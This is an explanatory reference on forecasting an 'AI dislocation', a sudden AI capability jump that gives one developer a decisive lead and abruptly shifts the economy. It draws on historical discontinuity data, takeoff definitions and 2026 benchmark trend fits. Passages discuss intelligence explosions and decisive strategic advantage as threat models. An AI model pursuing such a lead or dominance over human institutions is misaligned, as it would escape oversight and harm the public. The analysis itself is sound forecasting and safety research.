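# Forecasting an AI dislocation: how to assign probabilities to a sudden decisive capability lead and its economic consequences

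## What counts as an AI dislocation, and what would have to happen?

An AI dislocation is a chain of three events. AI capability jumps far ahead of its recent trend, the jump gives one developer or country a lead that rivals cannot soon close, and output, jobs or share prices change abruptly as a result. No such chain has yet occurred, so forecasters have no past cases to count and must estimate the probability from indirect evidence, such as the history of other technologies, trends in AI, economic models, market prices and expert judgement.

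In one possible version, a company finishes a system in the spring of 2028 that can do most of the company's research, and within a year the company makes the progress the industry had expected by 2031. Its closest competitor is still well over a year behind at Christmas. Firms that buy the new system stop hiring programmers, accountants and claims handlers, and then begin to lay them off. Share prices fall by a third in a few weeks and unemployment climbs by several points. Another version starts with the same system and the same lead but ends in an economic boom.

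The best-known picture of the last step is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published in February 2026. In the memo, as Fortune (2026) summarised it, the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen 38%, unemployment stands at 10.2%, and mass displacement of white-collar workers has pushed the economy into a deflationary spiral. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) questioned the assumptions that companies could shed staff so quickly and that Washington would not respond forcefully. The crisis in these summaries requires very capable AI and fast adoption, but it does not require one developer to be far ahead of the others, so it would not by itself be an AI dislocation.

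### Neighbouring ideas

"Dislocation" has no settled definition in writing on AI. In finance the word has a narrower sense. *Financial Market Dislocations* (Pasquariello, 2014) uses it for periods when markets under stress misprice many assets by large amounts. An AI dislocation need not involve mispricing, since a sharp fall in share prices may be a correct response to news.

The nearest established term is "takeoff", but its users disagree about its meaning too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls minutes to days fast and months to years moderate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff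 slow if economic output completes a four-year doubling before it completes its first one-year doubling. A laboratory could therefore go from human-level to superintelligent AI within days, which Bostrom would call fast, while economic output barely changed.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a level of capability, whereas a dislocation is a change. Several developers could reach human level within the same few months and exactly on trend, without a jump or a lead. Forecasts of AGI are also poor substitutes for forecasts of economic change. In a 2023 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. A computer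 scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major labour impact until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Fast but steady progress is a different case. If capability has risen steeply for years, another steep year continues the trend, however startling the newest system is. Steady progress can still end in a sudden economic shock. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which some firms employ only people and others use only machines. AI improves smoothly, but past a certain point the human-only firms can no longer survive in equilibrium, and they all disappear at once. Unemployment may rise slowly at first and then spike. This is a theoretical possibility, and the model does not predict when it would happen, but it shows that the third event in the chain can happen without the first.

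An AI investment bust may look like a dislocation on a share chart, but it has nearly the opposite cause. Investors conclude that AI will earn less than they had hoped, and companies cancel data centres. Deloitte's downside case for the US economy describes such a bust, according to a second-hand summary in Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026). In that scenario, companies find that they have overinvested in AI, business spending falls in 2027 and 2028, and unemployment reaches 6.5%. Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) instead models a slump caused by AI working well. Each firm has good reason to replace workers, the lost wages reduce demand, and weaker demand pushes firms to adopt still more AI.

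### The three links

Write J for the capability jump, L for the decisive lead and E for the economic change. The probability of the whole chain is then

P(dislocation) = P(J) × P(L given J) × P(E given J and L)

The second factor is the probability of a decisive lead given a jump, and the third is the probability of abrupt economic change given both a jump and a decisive lead. The first factor depends on the period in question and what the forecaster knows at its start.

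An example with invented numbers shows why the conditions matter. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. A jump happens in 20 of them. A decisive lead appears in 10, of which 8 are among the 20 with a jump. The economy lurches in 15, of which 6 are among the 8 with both a jump and a lead. The formula gives 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.06, matching the 6 futures in which the full chain occurs. A forecaster who multiplied the three unconditional probabilities would get 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.003, which is too low by a factor of 20. A forecaster who used the 15% chance of an economic lurch as the chance of a dislocation would get an estimate that is too high.

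There are reasons to expect the links to depend on one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that ties the lead to the jump. The argument is that once AI systems do most AI research, progress depends mainly on the quality of the best system available, so the first developer to reach that point moves fastest and its lead grows. The strongest form of this idea is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more hardware. The third link could go either way. A leader might sell its system to everyone at once, or keep it in-house, where, as Sarma and colleagues point out, very fast progress could have little immediate effect on the economy.

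### Trend breaks, accelerations and leads

A jump can take two forms. Suppose the best system's score on some capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. In a *trend break*, a single new system scores 30 points above the trend line, three years ahead of schedule. Progress may then return to 10 points a year. In an *acceleration*, the yearly gain itself rises, say to 20 points, and stays there. No single system has to be surprising, but after three years the best score is also three years ahead of the old trend.

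A *capability lead* is the time the best rival needs to match the leader's current system. If every developer's score rises by 30 points in the same month, that is a large trend break but creates no new lead. A lead can open without any jump, for instance if rivals lose access to advanced chips and stall.

### A working definition for 2027 to 2031

The tests in the table are original to this reference. All three must be met within the five years to the end of 2031.

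| Link | Test | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump (J) | Within 12 months, the best AI system gains at least three years of progress at the recent rate | A broad capability index |
| Decisive lead (L) | For six months, no rival comes within one year of progress of the leader | The same index, compared by developer or by country |
| Economic change (E) | Within two years of the jump, and attributable to AI: US real GDP growth above 6% a year, or unemployment up 3 percentage points in 12 months, or a broad US share index up or down 30% in three months | Official US statistics and share prices |

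A natural measure for J is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The "recent rate" is the average over the two years before the 12 months begin, so that a jump doesn't raise the rate it is compared with. A broad index is safer than any single test because a test's scoring method can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a system's success rate on each step of a ten-step problem improves from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 60%. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly showed smooth improvement once the researchers replaced pass-or-fail marking with a continuous measure.

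L is harder to test. Amadori and colleagues define a "decisive strategic advantage" as superiority sufficient for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world, and no index can establish that in advance. A one-year gap that lasts six months is a proxy, and it may miss some decisive leads and count some that aren't decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion. Proponents of what the paper calls the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without ever letting one actor prevail over all the others. A forecaster must also specify whether the rivals are companies or countries. If two American companies were level with each other but two years ahead of every foreign company, the United States would pass the test but neither company would. A developer that keeps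 its best system private could pass both J and L without anyone outside knowing.

The difficulty with E lies in the words "attributable to AI". The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 would have met both the unemployment and the share-price thresholds. A contract on the prediction exchange Kalshi shows what happens without an attribution test. According to the rules on Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, it pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028:

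- unemployment above 10%
- the S&P 500 down more than 30% from its level at issue
- home values down more than 10% over a year in any of six named cities
- the labour share of national income below 50%
- consumer prices lower than a year earlier

An ordinary financial crisis could satisfy three of these without any contribution from AI. Kalshi reported in March 2026 that traders had raised the implied probability of such a slump from about 10% to over 30%, but that figure includes slumps from any cause.

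Attribution here means that the change follows from what AI systems do after the jump, or from what investors then newly expect them to do. This excludes a collapse in AI spending because the technology disappointed, and a market scare without a jump. For example, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the Citrini memo itself had helped to cause a market dip, which would not count. Reasonable people will still disagree about some cases, so anyone who put this question to a forecasting panel would have to name a judge beforehand.

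### What happens when a threshold moves

Small changes to these tests change the question being forecast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace since. At the seven-month rate, three years of progress is about five doublings, or a 35-fold increase, compared with a 3.3-fold increase in an ordinary year. If the doubling time fell to four months, a year would bring only 1.75 years of progress at the old rate. That would be a real acceleration, but it would fail a test requiring three years of progress and pass one requiring one and a half. If four months were already the recent doubling time, three years of progress would mean nine doublings, or a 512-fold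 increase.

The lead test is just as sensitive to how long a lead must last. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four developers released major models, and each briefly claimed top positions on capability benchmarks before the next overtook it. The releases were 1, 6 and 17 days apart, so three leads would have qualified in those weeks if one day were enough.

An economy that grows 6% a year doubles in about 12 years. Christiano's *slow* takeoff, with a doubling in four years, needs about 19% a year, so E's growth threshold is far lower than those in most writing on takeoff. It is still high by the standards of ordinary economic forecasts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. If underlying growth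 is 2%, reaching 6% takes another four points, at least eight times as much as AI adds in that scenario. GDP may also miss much of AI's effect. Axios noted that broadcast television remade family life but barely showed up in the statistics.

The unemployment threshold matters most for excluding ordinary recessions. Deloitte's downside figure of 6.5% would meet a 3-point test only if unemployment had been 3.5% or lower within the previous 12 months. With a 2-point test, a starting rate of 4.5% would be enough, so only the attribution rule could exclude the bust.

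Changing one test also changes the probabilities further down the chain. Requiring five years of progress instead of three makes J less likely, but it probably makes L more likely given J, because a bigger jump leaves rivals further behind. A forecaster therefore cannot safely combine P(J) from one source with P(L given J) from another unless both define a jump the same way.

### Some forecasting terms

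A *base rate* is how often an event has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. If 12 of the last 40 trains on a line ran late, the base rate of lateness is 30%. The base rate depends on which reference class you choose. If 10 of those trains ran on snowy days and 9 of the 10 were late, the base rate for snowy days is 90%. Forecasters of AI face the same choice with much less to guide them. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity in US manufacturing lagged adoption by two to four decades, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Electric power and popular software are both plausible reference classes for AI, and they suggest very different speeds for the third link. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* favors the slower speed for most sectors, and points out that automated telephone exchanges were possible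 in the 1920s but human operators kept working long afterward.

The *outside view* starts from such a frequency and ignores the details of the case at hand. The *inside view* starts from those details. For example, a passenger who knows that the track is clear and the driver has arrived may expect today's train to be on time, whatever its past record. A model of how AI might automate AI research is an inside view, and a count of past technologies that jumped ahead of their trends is an outside view.

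*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Someone who gives a 30% chance of a late train on each of 100 mornings is well calibrated if the train is late on about 30 of them. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a person can meet it by saying 30% every day without looking out of the window. Someone who says 90% on snowy days and 10% on other days is equally well calibrated if the train is late at those rates.

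A *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known, distinguishes the two forecasters. The most common one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Over the 40 days, the person who always says 30% averages 0.21 and the one who checks for snow averages 0.09. Forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is q, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

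Both tools need many resolved questions, but whether a dislocation occurs by 2031 is a single question about a rare event. If none occurs, a forecaster who said 2% scores 0.0004 and one who said 10% scores 0.01. Both scores are close to perfect, although the second forecaster thought a dislocation five times as likely as the first did.

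## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

The main count of past cases for an outside view of capability jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical case studies that the research group AI Impacts last substantially updated in 2020. The group calls a trend break a "discontinuity".

### How AI Impacts measured trend breaks

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for metrics with a historical record. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, the metric could be the cotton ginned per worker per day or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. The choice often depended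 on which data they could find. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

AI Impacts then calculated how many years of earlier progress each new data point represented. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the trend break is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a break of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large", so this one is moderate. Because the method subtracts the time that has passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once shows no break.

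Calling a result "robust" takes judgement, because a point far from the fitted line is not very surprising when the earlier data are sparse or erratic. A researcher decided in each case whether the new point clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a break of at least ten years, and 12 (32%) contained one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), an AI Impacts update, lists the ten events that caused the large, robust breaks, from the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC to a new superconductor in 1987. The average trend had about one such break per thousand years, which is compatible with the 32% because many of the records span centuries.

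### Nuclear weapons, the telegraph and bandwidth

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as potent (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. Early atomic bombs brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 to manufacture, or $111,000 with development costs included. These figures are rough, and they compare a complete bomb with bare explosive. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much per death as conventional firebombing.

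The transatlantic telegraph broke its trend twice. Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship, which took more than a week. For short messages, the first cable was a jump in speed equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it barely worked. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and by Grace's estimate a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. An engineer tried to strengthen the signal by raising the voltage and destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable's life at six weeks. The second cable, in 1866, was another jump, of 1,335 years. It brought reliable service, and with it the effect on markets, eight years after the first jump in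 capability.

The bandwidth-distance product, another measure of telecommunications, multiplies the amount of information a link can carry per second by the distance it travels. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no break of more than ten years in this measure between 1840 and 2015, although two of the largest breaks in the collection occurred in a different telecommunications measure during that period. The page has carried a warning about uncorrected errors since 2023, though the group thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.

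### From 32% to a yearly probability

The researchers looked for jumps among technologies already suspected of having them, so AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for similar trends in general. However, the method may miss some jumps, because some records cover only a short period and the robustness test excludes cases with poor data. The printing press fails that test, although the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the press was invented.

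The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid picking technologies because they had jumped. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. After quick reading on each, he judged that 19 had a trend break, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not, and he posted his ratings in the discussion of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. He rated 12 of the breaks as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The big breaks include aviation, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Ceramics, condoms and the roller coaster probably had no break. Sempere didn't measure how many years ahead of trend each break was, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many.

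He then turned the 24% into a yearly rate:

1. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust breaks. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%.
2. He measured how long each technology took to reach its first big break, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance per year.
3. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives a prior of 0.1% a year for a technology about which the forecaster knows nothing else.

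This matches AI Impacts' 0.001, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on when Sempere started counting. If he had counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait would have been 1,055 years and his prior would have been about a tenth as large.

For AI he raised both numbers, to a 30% chance that the technology has a large robust break at some point and a 2% chance per year if it does. He said he had no principled derivation for these numbers and was drawing on his experience as a forecaster. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a trend break. Other participants replied that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between a model's size and its performance.

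Over five years, the two priors become

general prior: 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

adjusted for AI: 0.30 × (1 − 0.98⁵) = 0.30 × 0.096 ≈ 3%

Neither figure is a probability for J, because J requires three years of progress within 12 months, which AI Impacts would record as a break of only two years. A break of 100 years is far more extreme, especially in a fast-moving field. METR's task lengths doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate even ten years of progress would mean about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. AI could therefore meet the test for J several times without adding to AI Impacts' count.

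In the group's own chess data, the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 show no break of more than ten years, so chess counts as a smooth trend. But AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, Grace's review of arguments about AI, identifies a 2007 break of a little over five years. Her 2020 update revises this to a four-year break in 2008. Either would be big enough for J if chess were the index. One such break in 34 years implies a probability of about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. This is very weak evidence because it rests on one break in one game, and a broad index should be steadier than chess. Still, the probability is clearly much higher when the required jump is a couple of years rather than a century.

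J also includes accelerations, which AI Impacts did not count as breaks. Grace noticed a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a trend break. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a trend break should also expect faster progress after it.

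### Hindsight, metrics and reference classes

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that a researcher with enough archival work and enough variables to choose from can make anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the spread of the coronavirus. He thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. For example, the development of big ships may look gradual on a European chart, but the Aztecs had no chance to observe that development.

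Sempere answered that he had not smoothed away any jumps. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a big break, partly because German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If hindsight did hide jumps, his 24% would be too low. Gwern is right that a smooth capability curve is little comfort to the people affected, so the definition of a dislocation includes a separate test for economic change. His point is weaker as a criticism of the counts, because a free choice of variables can create jumps as easily as it removes them.

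How far a technology jumped ahead of its trend depends on the curve used to describe the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. AI forecasters face the same choice of curve, and an accelerating curve fitted to past progress makes the next acceleration look normal. The test for J avoids this problem by fixing the comparison in advance.

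The kind of metric matters as well. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, such as the size of ships, and found large breaks in 11 of them, including breaks that were not robust. It classed six as product performance proxies, which are closer to the purpose of the product, such as cotton ginned per person per day. None of those had a large break. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most, and find plenty of small ones. A broad index of AI capability is more like a performance proxy than like the length of a ship, which supports a low base rate. But six trends is a small sample. Even if 39% of all performance proxies had large breaks, a sample of six would contain none about one time in twenty.

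The remaining choice is the reference class. The table converts several candidates into five-year probabilities of a very large break.

| Reference class | Chance per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in the AI Impacts collection | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| AI Impacts trends with at least one large robust break | 0.2% | 1% |
| Any technology, by Sempere's prior | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Technologies that Sempere rated as having a big break, since 1750 | about 1% | 5% |
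| AI, by Sempere's adjustment | 2%, with a 30% chance that it applies | 3% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, and the data don't show which row AI belongs in. Using the second or fourth row means assuming that AI is the sort of technology that jumps, which is part of what the forecaster wants to find out. It is also unclear whether AI is one technology or many. A broad field has more chances to produce a break somewhere, but most of those breaks would be narrow. For example, a leap in diagnosing cancer from scans would matter a great deal to hospitals but hardly move a general index.

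One participant in the discussion of Sempere's ratings found 24% reasonable as the chance of a huge jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches roughly human level well below 5%. A whole-history figure does overstate the risk at any particular moment. However, J covers a jump at any point from 2027 to 2031, whether or not it coincides with the arrival of human-level AI.

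### Is AI different from other technologies?

Grace's review considers 11 arguments that AI is unusually likely to jump. It finds none of them convincing, but treats the question as open.

One argument from evolution is that humans are close relatives of chimpanzees but vastly more successful, so a small step in brain design may have brought an enormous gain in ability. The review replies that evolution was not selecting for engineering or physics, so developers aiming at those skills would probably have produced something a little worse than a human first. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. The argument would be stronger if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

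Intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm that would let whoever finds it leap ahead. But according to the review, few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps. A related argument is that a developer with one advanced system can quickly run a huge number of copies, but that is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, yet the players it replaces were only slightly worse. On this view, copying can only amplify a jump that has already happened.

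The argument from thresholds is harder to dismiss. Boats may improve steadily for centuries, but their usefulness changes abruptly when one can finally reach the next island. The review replies that if a gun that fires at 500 metres per second were worth a hundred times as much as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to build it. The technical measure would then jump, but value for money would change little. The review cites nuclear weapons as an example, and they fit the argument well during the Second World War.

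AI Impacts' list shows that thresholds can produce very large breaks from trend. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but they could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one managed it in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so 16 years of progress in aircraft speed appeared in the record at once. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar break in 1957, because a ballistic missile must be extremely fast to travel that far. AI agents could have a similar threshold in reliability. A system that usually fails somewhere in a month-long project may be worth little to an employer until one more ordinary improvement means that it usually finishes.

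Many of the review's replies also rest on the same premise, that jumps are rare even though a given mechanism is common in other technologies. These replies are weaker now than when the review appeared, because the group had then verified only about five breaks of more than ten years, and its finished investigation found 88 (20 of them robust). Grace wrote in 2020 that breaks were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

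In the review, Grace separately considers the argument that if AI speeds up its own improvement, progress could resemble a jump even if no single step was large. She replies that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate events. She would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth, and economists and AI researchers have since built such models.

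### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's safety plans assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If this assumption holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

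One argument against expecting sudden jumps applies to fields where many people are working hard on the same goal. Research in such a field splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternatives, progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and lucky breaks tend to average out. Researchers also pick the easiest gains first, which makes a single decisive insight harder to find later.

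Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts work as evidence that large jumps are rare in fields of this kind. It only partly supports their claim, because it did not compare heavily optimised measures with neglected ones, and in 2020 Grace still listed the effect of effort as an open question. But it found no large breaks among the six performance proxies, which fits their argument. They also cite evidence from AI itself, where scores averaged over many tests have been fairly predictable from computing power and sudden leaps have mostly occurred on narrow tasks.

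They consider threshold effects the best argument on the other side. A model might gain many abilities at once when its reasoning reaches some minimum level of coherence, just as asking a model to reason step by step only begins to help once the model is large enough. They answer that other fields have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare there. Grace's review gives the same reply, and the Atlantic crossings of 1919 and 1957 count against both.

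The most important part of their position for forecasting J is that they expect capability to improve smoothly relative to its inputs, but not necessarily over time. For example, a huge and sudden investment in the atomic bomb produced a leap in explosive power within five years, but explosive power per dollar did not clearly improve. Similarly, a developer whose AI systems did the work of a hundred times as many researchers could make several years of progress in one year while staying on trend for the effort expended.

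Shah and colleagues acknowledge "a significant chance" of a large discontinuous jump with respect to time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. J is a test of progress over 12 months, so their continuity argument lowers its probability only while research effort grows at roughly its usual pace. Sempere similarly thought his own numbers might apply only while humans were doing the research. Both historical collections contain only technologies that people invented, so neither can show how often a technology jumps once it does its own research.

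## Has AI jumped ahead of its own trend?

Forecasters can search AI's own record for breaks, much as AI Impacts searched the records of ships and telegraph cables. The record begins in 2023, so it is too short to contain a break equal to a century of progress. But J requires only three years of progress within 12 months, and the data are good enough to show whether a break of that size has happened yet.

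### Measuring a gap in months

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. This lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a group that charts Epoch's data, points out that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

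Measuring a jump means fitting a line to the record-setting scores, finding how far a new model lies above the line, and dividing by the slope. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. The first is OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and the last is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. A least-squares line through their scores starts at 137.3 and rises 14.2 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch reports. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 around 10 November 2026, 2.16 years after o1-mini, and Globaia gives its score as 174. Then

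expected score: 137.3 + 14.2 × 2.16 = 168.0

gap: 174 − 168.0 = 6.0 points

months ahead: 6.0 ÷ 14.2 × 12 = 5.1

The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. An interval of the same width around 174 would put Fable 5.2 between two and eight months ahead.

### The acceleration of 2024

The line starts in September 2024 because progress was slower before then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by 90%. It also reports that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The difference is larger between model types, with scores rising 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

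Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up on four measures of capability. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well they predicted the following six months. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index). Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

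The link to reasoning models is plausible but hard to isolate, because within the same few months developers also began using more computing power when models answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three accelerating measures are weighted heavily toward those subjects, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

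Reasoning models brought both a trend break and an acceleration, the combination that Grace noticed in older technologies. The record was 130.0 when o1-mini scored 136.6. At 6 points a year, that score came about ten months early, or 3 to 13 months early given the interval around it.

That result depends heavily on using 6 as the trend. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by only 1.4 points. A forecaster who took those 13 months as the trend would have counted the following year's 17 points as about 13 years of progress. The two-year baseline in J reduces this problem, but a slow period can still make the next year look extraordinary.

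Scores stayed close to the newer trend until the summer of 2026. All 13 lie within 2.2 points of the fitted line, which is less than two months of progress, and at the end of July the record was about 1.5 points below it. The five-month gap in November would be the largest since the line began, but part of it may come from the index, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's earlier table lists it at 126, so the line and the 174 may not be on quite the same scale. The whole gap also did not come from one release, since Google's Gemini 4 models had set the frontier shortly before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

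Newer models are also harder to score. Fable 5 refuses some prompts or passes them to an older model, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one composite index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed that it led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra was scored on all 122 tasks and Fable on only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

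### Claude Mythos Preview

The most disputed candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because of what it called a large increase in capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead.

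Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI, which uses different benchmarks. On that version, the trend line through eight Claude models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above it.

The blogger pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*, used public data and found much smaller gaps.

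| Measure | Model | Months ahead of trend | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's cyber index | Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Epoch's cyber index | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Pooled public cyber tests | Mythos Preview | 0.75 | 90th percentile: 2.6 |
| Anthropic's own index | Mythos Preview | 5 | not stated |
| Anthropic's own index | Opus 4.7 | 0.9 | not stated |
| Estimated ECI, Epoch's benchmarks | Mythos Preview | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
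| Estimated ECI, revised benchmarks | Mythos Preview | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |

Much of the disagreement about cybersecurity arises because people tested different versions of the model on different tasks. Some evaluators had an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. One of the results that pointestimate found almost exactly on trend came from a Microsoft benchmark, and Epoch lists that result under the early checkpoint.

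Several of the first tests were also close to saturation, meaning the best models were near the highest achievable score, so their scores could differ only slightly. On a benchmark called CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. The forecaster pointestimate regarded the test as unsaturated and took this result as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch suspects the test is essentially saturated, because some problem descriptions are too vague and the instructions are unclear. Epoch also used harder benchmarks that appeared later, and much of the seven-month gap comes from them. Epoch's estimate for cybersecurity is the better one, though its interval is wide.

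But the seven months mostly reflect one skill, exploiting known software flaws. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's programme had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. With more spending, older models could have produced much of that rise.

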